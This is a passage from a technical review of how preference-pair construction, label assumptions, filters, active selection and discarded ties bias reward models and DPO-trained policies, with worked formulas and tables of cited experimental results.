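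We can work out exactly what a reward model learns from assumed labels. Let $p_S(y \mid x)$ and $p_W(y \mid x)$ be the probabilities that the strong and weak models write response $y$ to prompt $x$. Given two responses, one from each model, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the strong model wrote the first:

$$\frac{p_S(y_1 \mid x)\; p_W(y_2 \mid x)}{p_S(y_2 \mid x)\; p_W(y_1 \mid x)}$$

The logarithm of these odds is a difference between two rewards, as in the Bradley–Terry model, with

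$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_S(y \mid x)}{p_W(y \mid x)}$$

The best-fitting reward model therefore detects which response the strong model wrote. A feature's weight depends only on how well it distinguishes the two models, not on anyone's preferences. In the example, emoji get a weight of 2.60 and correctness gets 0.98.

Training a policy on this reward can exaggerate the strong model's habits. If the starting model uses emoji in 10% of its answers and $\beta = 0.5$, the trained policy will use them in 95% of otherwise identical answers, compared with 60% for the strong model.

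### Training on each kind of pair

Huang and Goyal tested the three constructions with 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. For the mixed-source pairs, Gemma-2-9B wrote one response and the weaker Mistral-7B wrote the other. Every pair was labeled on the assumption that Gemma's response was better, but an existing reward model, ArmoRM, scored it higher in only about 70% of them. They then trained small language models on the pairs with direct preference optimisation. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model picks its answers over GPT-4's, and the AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length. GSM8K tests school mathematics.

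| Training pairs | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 12.6% | 8.9% | 23.3% |
| Both responses from Llama 2, scored | 22.4% | 16.7% | 21.5% |
| Both from Gemma, scored | 15.9% | 11.6% | 23.8% |
| Both from Mistral, scored | 15.5% | 10.4% | 21.8% |
| Gemma against Mistral, scored | 14.1% | 10.6% | 22.2% |
| Gemma against Mistral, Gemma assumed to win | 13.3% | 6.7% | 18.6% |

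The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same responses and differ only in about 30% of the labels. Assumed labels gave worse results on all three benchmarks. Huang and Goyal say the resulting model is worse than the one they started with, which is true for Arena-Hard and GSM8K but not for the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score.

Changing those labels made every trait typical of Gemma's responses a better predictor of the winner, but it also trained the model to prefer many responses that ArmoRM had scored lower. Flipping the same number of labels at random would help separate these effects, because it would add errors without making a response's source more predictive of the winner.

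After training with assumed labels, the model used more emoji, bold text and bullet points in its answers, which suggests that style played a part. Of the ten tokens (words or pieces of words) whose frequency rose most, Huang and Goyal classed five as emoji. Markers for bold text and bullet points were also much more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. The evidence that the emoji came from the training data is weaker, because the only "emoji" token they name as more common in both the model's answers and the chosen responses is the code for a line break.

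They saw something similar in mathematics. For 6,725 problems from GSM8K, they labelled human-written solutions "chosen" and Llama 2's own solutions "rejected". The human-written solutions contained more digits. After training, Llama 2 also wrote more digits, often in repetitive and nonsensical calculations, and its accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%.

To compare the datasets more broadly, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to name the three most prominent differences between paired responses. They counted a difference as desirable if it concerned a relevant quality, such as truthfulness, and the chosen response was better in that respect. Desirable differences made up 39.9% of the total with scored labels and 36.3% with assumed labels. The researchers used the same method to compare Llama 2's answers before and after training, and the shares were 28.7% with scored labels and 18.8% with assumed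 labels. A difference of 3.6 percentage points in the data therefore went with a difference of 9.9 points in what the model learned.

It is less clear that same-source pairs are better than mixed pairs labeled by score. For the same-source datasets, the researchers generated five responses to each prompt and paired the highest-scored with the lowest-scored, a practice the next section examines. For the mixed pairs, they initially took only one response from each model. When they also chose mixed pairs with the widest score gap from a larger pool, the AlpacaEval score rose from 14.1% to 16.2%, slightly above the scores for pairs written entirely by Gemma or entirely by Mistral. Llama 2's own responses still worked much better, but this may be more because the model was trained on its own output than because the pairs didn't mix sources.

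### Measuring how much of a difference is useful

Huang and Goyal propose a score for each pair, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), which compares the difference in quality with the total difference between the responses:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the chosen response's ArmoRM reward minus the rejected one's. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the starting model gives the two responses. A pair scores highly if one response is clearly better but the two are otherwise similar.

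For Llama 2, the average score was about $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ for pairs of its own responses, $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ for mixed pairs with scored labels and $0.4 \times 10^{-5}$ for mixed pairs with assumed labels. Assumed labels gave a lower score than scored labels because a pair counts negatively when the assumed winner has the lower reward, which halved the average margin.

Across the training sets, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, 0.49 with improvement on Arena-Hard, and only 0.20 with improvement on MT-Bench, which tests longer conversations. The researchers also used DCRM to choose better pairs from existing responses. With responses from Gemma and Mistral, this raised Llama 2's AlpacaEval score from 14.1% to 16.8%. Choosing by reward margin alone raised it to 16.2%, so the distance terms added little. They added more for Llama-3.2-1B, whose score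 rose from 20.0% to 21.7% with the margin alone and to 24.5% with the full measure.

DCRM can't identify a spurious correlation by itself, because it is computed separately for each pair. For example, if exactly one response in each pair contains emoji, emoji predict the label perfectly when that response always wins, but not at all when it wins half the time. DCRM could be identical in both cases. It also relies on an existing reward model to measure quality, so if that model scores responses with emoji higher, DCRM will count emoji as a useful difference.

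### Do reward models favor certain models' styles?

If mixed sources teach reward models to recognise particular writers, their scores should depend on whose style a response resembles. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested for this in five reward models. They measured how familiar a response $y$ is to a language model $m$ by the log-probability that $m$ gives it, divided by its length in bytes:

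$$s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}$$

Simple, predictable text gets a high value from every language model, so the researchers measured each response's relative familiarity to a model by taking that model's value and subtracting the median value from the other nine models in a panel of ten. If a response scores −0.50 with one model and the median of the other nine is −0.55, its relative familiarity to that model is +0.05. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between relative familiarity and reward across 4,800 responses that 24 language models wrote to real user prompts.

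The correlations were weak on average. Their mean absolute value was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model, or about 1% of the variation in reward ranks. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to +0.37. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to responses that were relatively familiar to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The strongest negative correlations were with familiarity to Gemma-2-9B (−0.23, for one reward model) and Llama-2-7B (−0.21, for another).

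Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models learned these styles from their training data, since responses from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families are common in public preference datasets. They did not test this by training reward models on different mixtures of sources. Direct exposure also can't be the whole explanation for their results. The oldest reward model dates from 2023, so it can't have been trained on responses from Qwen2.5, which dates from 2024, but its rewards still had a correlation of 0.18 with familiarity to Qwen2.5.

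Another possible explanation is quality, since text that is relatively likely under Qwen2.5 may simply be better. The researchers also pooled responses to different prompts. If Qwen2.5 is unusually good at predicting answers to coding questions, and reward models score those answers higher, likelihood and reward will correlate even if style doesn't affect which of two answers to the same question scores higher. Such a correlation wouldn't affect policy training, which depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt.

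The correlations remained when the team changed the panel of models, the length adjustment and the type of correlation, but these checks don't rule out either explanation. A more direct test would be to train two reward models on the same prompts with different response sources, then use them to score rewrites that change the style but not the content. A later section covers whether reward models can memorise which model wrote a response.

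### Letting an algorithm choose the comparisons

Developers usually have many more pairs of responses than they can label. In active selection, an algorithm chooses which pairs to label next. It typically starts by fitting a reward model to a small set of labelled pairs. It then estimates how much labelling each remaining pair would improve the model. Raters label the pairs with the highest estimates, the algorithm refits the reward model, and the cycle repeats.

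Many methods choose pairs whose predicted reward difference is very uncertain. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that the choice should also depend on whether the winner is in doubt. Suppose the estimated reward difference is 3.0 ± 2.0 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range is above zero, so the winner is already clear. The second range includes zero, so a label for that pair is more useful. Zhao and Jun therefore concentrate on pairs whose range includes zero.

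This kind of rule can link features that are unrelated in the pool. Suppose the current reward model gives correctness and length equal weight. Among pairs that differ in at least one of these features, it predicts equal rewards only when one answer is correct and short and the other is wrong and long. If the algorithm chooses only these pairs, correctness and length will have a correlation of −1 across them. The predicted reward difference is a collider because both features affect it.

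Active selection is input-dependent if the algorithm chooses each pair before seeing its label and the developer keeps every label. Earlier labels affect which pairs come next, but not how raters judge those pairs. As with other input-dependent selection, the correlation between the features is harmless if the reward model is correctly specified, the chosen pairs vary enough, and the labels come from the people whose preferences matter. Zhao and Jun's theory assumes that the model can represent raters' choices exactly and that no pair is an exact tie.

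Comparing a correct short answer with a wrong long one shows only how much more raters value correctness than length, so the example above also needs other pairs, which can come from the initial random sample. But a reward model that can't detect correctness would learn from the chosen pairs to penalise length, just as the model that could detect only polish learned to penalise polish in the screened data.

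### Judge errors that random sampling hides

Active selection is riskier when a judge model provides the labels, because the algorithm may select pairs that the judge labels badly. Suppose people are indifferent to bullet points, but a judge model picks the answer with bullet points 60% of the time for coding questions and 40% of the time for essays. In a sample with equal numbers of both, these errors cancel out, so bullet points win 50% of the time and a reward model that ignores the type of question gives them no bonus. If an algorithm chooses coding questions for 80% of the comparisons, the same judge picks bullet points 56% of the time, and the reward model gives them a bonus of 0.24.

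Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, express this as a formula. For a pair $z$, let $\delta(z)$ be the judge model's probability of preferring the first response minus the human probability. Let $X(z)$ be the difference between the two responses' features, and let $\omega(z)$ be how many times more often the pair appears in the selected data than in a reference sample. The total push that judge errors give to the reward model's weights is

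$$b_{\text{selected}} = b_{\text{reference}} + \mathbb{E}_{\text{reference}}\big[(\omega(z) - 1)\,\delta(z)\,X(z)\big]$$

In the bullet-point example, $b_{\text{reference}}$ is zero. The error is +0.1 for coding questions, which appear 1.6 times as often after selection, and −0.1 for essays, which appear 0.4 times as often. With $X = 1$ for an answer with bullet points against one without, the second term is

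$$\tfrac12(0.6)(0.1) + \tfrac12(-0.6)(-0.1) = 0.06$$

which is the increase from 50% to 56%. Calibrating the judge model on a random sample doesn't solve this, because the calibration may fail on the selected pairs.

Biased labels can also cause harm without active selection. In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) trained simple classifiers to detect offensive tweets, using labels from the annotators who were most biased against tweets in African American English. As the classifiers received more labels, the gap in accuracy between dialects seemed to shrink when measured with the biased labels, but it grew when measured with more reliable ones. The pattern was similar for all five ways of choosing tweets, including random sampling. Random selection therefore doesn't protect against a biased judge, and the formula covers only the extra error that selection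 adds.

### Choosing pairs with the judge's bias in mind

Du and colleagues respond by estimating the human reward and the judge model's bias together. They assume that the log-odds of a human preferring the first response are $X\theta$ and the judge model's are $X\theta + Wa$, where $W$ describes features that may mislead the judge model. To separate $\theta$ from $a$, the selected pairs must include cases where $X$ and $W$ vary differently. With one feature of each kind, the useful information about human preferences in the judge model's labels is

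$$I = A - \frac{C^2}{D}$$

where $A$ is the information the labels would give about $\theta$ if the bias were known, $D$ is the information about the bias, and $C$ measures how much the two overlap.

One of their examples has two types of pair, with $X = 4$ and $W = 2$ in the first and $X = 2$ and $W = -4$ in the second. When $\theta$ and $a$ are near zero, a label on the first type contributes 4 to $A$ and a label on the second contributes 1, so an algorithm that maximizes only $A$ always picks the first. But $W$ is then always half of $X$, so the labels can't distinguish a human preference from the judge model's own bias, and the useful information per label is $4 - 2^2/1 = 0$. Choosing the first type two thirds of the time raises it to about 2.8.

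The full method, Nuisance-Adjusted Optimal Design (NAOD), first learns $W$ from past comparisons that both people and the judge model have labelled. It then searches the unlabelled pool for the most informative set of pairs, giving priority to the rewards that most affect the policy. It collects the judge model's labels only after fixing this set, then combines them with a smaller number of human labels.

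The method's expected loss, meaning the reward that the policy loses because of errors in the estimate, has two main parts:

$$\text{expected loss} \approx \frac{\Phi}{n} + \frac{C_P}{m}$$

The first part comes from having only $n$ new judge labels, and the second from having only $m$ past comparisons to learn the judge model's bias. The constants $\Phi$ and $C_P$ both depend on which pairs the algorithm selects. In one simulation, they were about 1.02 and 0.26, so the two parts were about equal when there were a quarter as many past comparisons as new labels.

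NAOD can therefore do worse than a simpler method if the developer knows little about the judge model. Another simulation, with 960 new labels, compared NAOD with a version that ignored the bias when choosing pairs. NAOD did worse with 480 or fewer past comparisons, about equally well with 960, and better with 1,920. Both versions corrected for the bias when estimating rewards. Leaving out that correction hurt performance far more. In a simulation with 3,840 judge labels, treating them as human labels made the loss about 40 times larger.

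### Does active selection save labels?

Zhao and Jun report that their algorithms learned more than existing methods from the same number of labels, on real and synthetic preference data. Du and colleagues compared methods at equal budgets, using 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They tested 17 judge models with 32 to 512 new human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. Their main measure was regret, the loss relative to a policy based on a reward fitted to a separate set of human labels.

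| How the algorithm chose pairs for the judge model | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on new human choices |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Least certain predictions | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Most information, ignoring judge bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Least overall uncertainty about the reward (D-optimal) | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD had 59% less regret than random selection. Even the two methods that ignored judge bias when choosing pairs reduced regret by more than 40%, although they also benefited from the correction when estimating rewards. Simply choosing the pairs with the least certain predictions was much worse than choosing at random, possibly because a model is also uncertain about pairs of nearly identical answers, and labels for those provide little information.

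The regret figures overstate the practical gain. NAOD predicted new human choices only 0.05 percentage points more accurately than random selection, a difference that could be due to chance. All the methods relied on 8,575 earlier comparisons labelled by both people and judge models, about 17 times the largest budget for new human labels. A developer who doesn't already have such data would have to pay for it first.

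The benefit of accounting for bias also depended on the judge model. Compared with the otherwise identical method that ignored bias when choosing pairs, NAOD reduced regret most for Llama-3-8B without instruction training and made almost no difference for the larger, instruction-trained Llama-3-70B. The gains tended to be larger where bias and human preference were harder to tell apart. All 17 judge models are several generations old, so the experiment doesn't show how much the adjustment would help with current ones.

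## What do filters and discarded ties do to the data?

Raters and judge models make mistakes, so developers rarely train on every label they collect. They drop pairs whose labellers disagree, pairs with similar scores, ties, and sometimes everything from a rater who seems unreliable. Many of these filters use the labels to decide what to drop, so they can change what a reward model learns no matter how much data remains.

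### Requiring a human and a judge model to agree

Suppose a person and a judge model compare the same two responses, and the developer keeps the pair only if both pick the same one. Let $p$ be the probability that the person prefers the first response and $q$ the probability that the judge model does. If they judge independently given the pair, both pick the first response with probability $pq$ and both pick the second with probability $(1-p)(1-q)$. Among the kept pairs, the log-odds of the first response winning are therefore

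$$\log\frac{pq}{(1-p)(1-q)} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

which is the human's log-odds plus the judge model's. A reward model trained on these pairs learns the sum of the two rewards.

For example, suppose people are indifferent to length, the judge model picks the longer response 70% of the time, and the filter keeps only pairs where they agree. Both pick the longer response in 35% of pairs and the shorter one in 15%. The longer response therefore wins 70% of the kept pairs, the same rate as if the judge model alone had labelled the data. The evidence that people are indifferent is lost with the discarded half, where they picked the longer response only 30% of the time.

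The filter can even reverse a human preference. If people pick the longer response 40% of the time, it wins 61% of the kept pairs. Adding a second judge model can strengthen the bias toward length. If people are indifferent to length and two judge models each independently favor the longer response 70% of the time, that response wins 84% of the pairs on which the person and both judges agree.

Keeping only the pairs where people and the judge model agree also strengthens the preferences they share. If each picks a correct answer over a wrong one 80% of the time, the correct answer wins 94% of the kept pairs, and its log-odds double from 1.39 to 2.77. The length bonus of 0.85 is then 31% of the weight on correctness, compared with 61% with the judge model's labels alone and zero with the human labels alone. The developer is therefore training on an equal mixture of human and machine preferences,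 even if they think of the filter as cleaning human data.

People and judge models may also react to the same things in a text, such as a factual error, which would make their choices less independent among pairs with a given length difference. This would weaken the effect but not remove it. Even if the judge model picked the longer response every time the person did, the longer response would win 62.5% of the kept pairs.

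### Requiring two people to agree

If both labellers are people with the same tastes, the filter exaggerates their preferences. When each labeller picks the friendlier answer 60% of the time, both pick it in 36% of pairs and both reject it in 16%, so it wins 69% of the pairs they agree on. Requiring three labellers to be unanimous raises this to 77% but keeps only 28% of the pairs.

This filter doubles the log-odds, so it can't create a preference where there was none. It leaves the ranking of responses unchanged if everyone has the same tastes. But doubling the reward has the same effect on the policy as halving $\beta$, the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With $\beta = 0.5$, a policy that began by writing friendly and neutral answers equally often would write friendly ones 69% of the time without the filter and 84% of the time with it. A developer could correct for this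 by halving the rewards, but only if every pair went through the same filter. If two people rated each medical answer and one person rated each coding answer, preferences about medical answers would look twice as strong.

The filter also makes minority preferences rarer in the data. If 70% of raters always prefer directness and 30% always prefer hedging, two randomly chosen raters who agree will both prefer directness 84% of the time. Whether that is an improvement depends on whom the raters are supposed to represent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes filtering or down-weighting items with high disagreement as current practice. The rule for HelpSteer3-Preference was less strict than requiring unanimity, since it allowed small disagreements.

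### Pairing the highest score with the lowest

Many developers let a model's scores decide both which responses to compare and which one wins. In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe doing this for a family of Japanese language models. They sampled four responses to each prompt and had the judge model gpt-oss-120b score them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. They paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, and kept the pair only if the top score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2 points. For safety prompts, they used a five-point scale and looser thresholds. This produced about 155,000 pairs for the smaller model and 144,000 for the larger one.

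Requiring a minimum score gap between paired responses can link features that are unrelated among the individual responses. Suppose a judge model gives one point for a correct answer and one for a long answer, and the developer requires a gap of two points. The only pairs that qualify contain a correct long answer and a wrong short one. A correct short answer and a wrong long one have equal scores, so that pair is discarded. In the remaining pairs, the correct answer is always the longer one, so the data can't show how much weight each feature should get. Active selection can create the opposite link.

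Real judge models' scores depend on many features, so the link will be weaker than in this example, but features that raise the score will still tend to occur together in pairs with large score gaps. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses also widens the difference in each of these features. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of four responses differ by 2.1 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.1 for two random responses. A feature that rises in proportion to the score will therefore differ about 1.8 times as much between winner and loser, whether it is accuracy or a habit that the judge model happens to reward.

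### What a length cap leaves behind

To reduce length bias, Liu and colleagues dropped every pair in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This makes length less useful for predicting the winner, but the longer answer can still win most of the remaining pairs.

Suppose a judge model picks an answer twice as long as its rival 70% of the time, and each doubling of length adds 0.85 to the log-odds of winning. An answer 1.5 times as long then wins 62% of the time, and one 1.2 times as long wins 56%, and both kinds of pair pass the cap. Because the cap applies regardless of which answer won, it doesn't change the relationship between length and winning. A reward model fitted to the remaining pairs will still learn a bonus of 0.85 per doubling, although less precisely, and may apply it to answers much longer than any the cap allowed.

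The cap also doesn't remove features that accompany length, such as headings and lists. It applies only to the final answer, but these models write out their reasoning first, and that reasoning can differ much more in length. The judge model was instructed not to penalise differences in reasoning length that came from different effort settings, but its scores may still be affected by them. A cap can also remove useful evidence, because when a question needs a long answer, the dropped pairs may include some in which a complete answer rightly beat an incomplete one.

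### Which score gaps train best?

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether the widest score gap, which might give the clearest labels, is also the best for training. They sampled 200 responses to each prompt, using prompts from UltraFeedback, and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. From these they selected seven: the highest, the lowest, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They then trained four language models on each of the 21 possible pairings with direct preference optimisation, producing 84 policies.

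Training worked poorly when the chosen and rejected responses were rated too closely. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval score of 34.6% when the chosen responses were two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected ones were one above it. The score was 48.2% when the rejected responses were two standard deviations below the mean instead. The usual method, which creates the widest gap by pairing the highest-rated response with the lowest, scored about three points less than that. With the usual method, raising the number of samples from 5 to 200 generally left performance flat or made it worse.

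The highest-lowest pairs had the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as a possible sign of overfitting. This would be consistent with the model learning a shortcut. The worst of 200 responses may have an obvious flaw, such as broken text, that is easy to recognise but teaches the model little about the difference between good and mediocre answers. The experiments didn't test this because they measured overall performance, not which features the models had learned.

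The team's final method pairs the best response from a large sample with the worst of only five. With 400 samples, it scored 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of all 400. Earlier work had reached 48.2% by pairing the best and worst of five, so most of the advantage comes from avoiding a very low-scoring rejected response. Exactly how low the rejected response should score is less certain. Xiao and colleagues use the worst of five to approximate a response two standard deviations below the mean, but if scores were normally distributed, it would average only 1.2 standard deviations below.

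### Discarding ties

A tie is the extreme case of a small gap, and developers often discard ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang et al., 2024) cites Llama 3, whose developers dropped pairs with similar responses before training. Whether the remaining labels still reflect people's preferences depends on how people decide that two answers are equally good. Statisticians have two standard models of this decision, and both add a parameter $\nu$ to the Bradley–Terry model to control how common ties are.

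In Davidson's model, from 1970, the probabilities of the three outcomes are in the ratio

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) : P(y_2 \succ y_1) : P(\text{tie}) = e^{r_1} : e^{r_2} : 2\nu\, e^{(r_1+r_2)/2}$$

Removing the ties leaves the ratio $e^{r_1} : e^{r_2}$, which is the Bradley–Terry model again. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains that Davidson's model is equivalent to two steps. The size of the reward gap determines whether there is a winner, and the usual Bradley–Terry probability then determines which response wins. Discarding ties therefore doesn't distort the odds, even if people declare far more ties for essays than for code. This follows from Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options don't depend on what other options are available. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) notes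 that Davidson's model allows ties without violating the axiom.

Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes instead that raters can't detect small differences. A rater declares a tie unless the perceived difference exceeds a threshold, $\log \nu$. With $\Delta = r_1 - r_2$, the odds after removing ties are

$$\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1)} = \frac{1+\nu e^{\Delta}}{1+\nu e^{-\Delta}}$$

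which equals the Bradley–Terry odds $e^{\Delta}$ only if $\nu = 1$, when there are no ties, or if $\Delta = 0$. Raters who have to choose may instead pick at random when they would have preferred to declare a tie. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove that under Rao and Kupper's model this makes preferences look weaker than they are. The table compares the log-odds that result from each practice when equally good responses tie half the time.

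| True reward gap | Ties discarded, Davidson | Ties discarded, Rao–Kupper | Ties replaced by random choices, Rao–Kupper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.98 | 2.54 |

Under Rao and Kupper's model, discarding ties therefore inflates small gaps by almost half and large ones by proportionally less. No Bradley–Terry reward can fit such data exactly. If three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, each neighbouring pair has log-odds of 1.47, so Bradley–Terry requires log-odds of 2.94 between the best and worst, but the table gives 2.80. Discarding ties also makes preferences look stronger where ties are more common. If essays produce more ties than code, a reward model may learn larger differences for essays even when people care equally about both.

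Neither model makes raters appear to favor a feature that doesn't matter to them, because two equally good responses still each win half of the remaining comparisons. That changes if raters declare ties more readily when they lean towards one kind of answer. Suppose raters lean towards a plain answer and a polished one equally often, but half of those who lean towards the plain answer call it a tie, while only a quarter of those who lean towards the polished one do. Once the developer discards the ties, the polished answer wins 60% of comparisons.

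Discarding ties also removes evidence that a feature is irrelevant. If two answers are equally correct but only one is polished, a tie shows that polish didn't matter to the rater. In Davidson's model with $\nu = 1$, such pairs tie 50% of the time, while pairs with a reward gap of 4 tie 21% of the time. The remaining data therefore contain a smaller share of the comparisons that could separate polish from correctness.

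In 2024, Chen and colleagues tried training on ties in translation experiments. They generated 32 translations of each sentence, scored them with an automatic metric, and treated the best and worst as a clear preference and the two closest as a tie. Adding the ties to ordinary direct preference optimisation, which had to treat one translation as the winner, made the results worse. Versions based on the two tie models could use the same pairs without this loss. Liu, Ge and Zhu had two language models look for ties in HH-RLHF, which has over 160,000 pairs. One found 847 and the other 3,553, so the number of ties depends heavily on the judge. Neither experiment used ties declared by people, so they don't show which tie model describes human raters better. A developer could find out by fitting both to a dataset that records human ties.

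### Removing inconsistent raters

Developers can also drop everything from raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such contradictions are common in two datasets. In PRISM, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, one person gave 100 to a request for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When raters scored two prompts with equivalent meanings, their scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

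If these errors were equally likely in either direction, removing the least consistent raters would reduce noise without changing the average. In PluriHarms, however, inconsistent raters were also more lenient. PluriHarms measured inconsistency as how much a person's ratings varied among prompts about the same kind of harm, relative to random sets of prompts that the person had rated. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the other half. The paper reports that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

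The 13 points are the difference between the two halves, although the paper describes them as the shift that filtering causes. If the halves gave equally many ratings, removing one would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The appendix also describes the reversals differently. In simulated votes by five raters, 17 prompts changed verdict when only consistent raters voted and 11 when only inconsistent raters did, both compared with votes by everyone.

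The link between consistency and strictness may also come partly from the scale. A strict rater who scores nearly every prompt about weapons close to 100 has little room to vary, while a lenient rater who distinguishes between those prompts may look inconsistent. The filter would then remove a real difference of opinion along with the noise. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the filter is unlikely to exclude a demographic group. However, the remaining raters can be representative in age and gender and still be unusually strict.

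The PluriHarms raters scored single prompts rather than comparing responses. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. If the same pattern occurred in comparisons between a refusal and a helpful answer, the filter might increase the reward for refusing, but this is a hypothesis.

### What filtering gains

The strongest reason to filter is that some labels are close to random. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and used it to calculate the reward gap for every training pair. They had GPT-4 judge 512 of the pairs 12 times each. In the 20% of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4 matched the human label 83% of the time. In the 20% with the smallest gaps, its judgements were less consistent, and on the pairs where they varied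 most, they matched the human label less than half the time.

Keeping only pairs with large gaps led to better policies. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each policy's answers to the chosen responses in the test data. For each of the two subsets, the table shows the best result among several sizes, so both look somewhat better than they would if the size had been fixed in advance.

| Starting model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset |
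|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

This filter is less dangerous than requiring agreement, because it depends on the size of the predicted gap and not on whether the human label matches the prediction. It keeps a pair with a large gap even if the rater chose the response with the lower score. It isn't entirely independent of the labels, because the reward model was trained on the same pairs and may have memorized some of their labels. Dropping every pair whose label contradicted the prediction would amount to requiring agreement with the reward model.

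On held-out pairs, reward models trained on filtered data picked the human-preferred response about as often as the other models, but were more confident in their choices. Lin and colleagues count this as better "calibrated accuracy", although higher confidence without higher accuracy could also mean that the rewards are exaggerated.

Removing too much data also hurt performance, which was usually best when Lin and colleagues kept 50–60% of the pairs. They suggest that with fewer pairs, the reward model learned an oversimplified preference. We would expect this if several attractive features occurred together in most of the pairs with the largest gaps, but they didn't measure which features the remaining pairs shared.

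## Do trained models exploit these correlations?

A spurious correlation does harm only if the trained model learns a shortcut, meaning that it relies on the spurious feature because that feature predicts the labels. In several experiments described in earlier sections, researchers deliberately built a correlation into the data and found that models learned it. Shortcuts that come from ordinary data collection are harder to identify, because nobody knows what labels the same raters would have given under a different procedure.

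### Pairs that reward models have to memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, compared reward models that had trained on a given pair with reward models that had not. For each pair they calculated its counterfactual memorisation:

$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair in training data}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

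Here $P(y_c \succ y_r)$ is the probability a reward model assigns to the rater's choice. If the average is 0.95 with the pair in the training data and 0.90 without it, the reward models learned nearly everything they needed from other pairs. If the averages are 0.90 and 0.30, the pair contradicts what they learned from the other pairs, and they had to memorise it. A difference of 0.05 could also come from 0.25 and 0.20, so the team analysed both averages as well as the difference.

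They used about 58,000 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from the English-language part of Community Alignment. For each dataset, they drew 25 training subsets and trained a separate reward model on each, starting from Llama-3.2-1B. Each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from the other five. They kept each person's ratings together so that a model couldn't learn someone's tastes from some ratings and apply them to the rest. To study memorisation, they trained for three passes through the data, although one pass gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs (65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment, compared with 63% and 69% after three). A developer who stopped after one pass would probably see less memorisation.

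Next, the researchers looked for properties of the pairs that predict these averages. They used automatic tools to label every response for 84 features, such as length, emotion, politeness and whether it complied with the request. Information about the raters and the response sources came from the datasets. A small neural network then predicted the averages from this information, and the researchers used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, to measure how much each group of features contributed. Higher numbers in the table mean a larger contribution.

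| Feature group | PRISM, pair in training data | PRISM, pair held out | Community Alignment, pair in training data | Community Alignment, pair held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each response | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Strength of the preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusals, disclaimers | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
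| Rater's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

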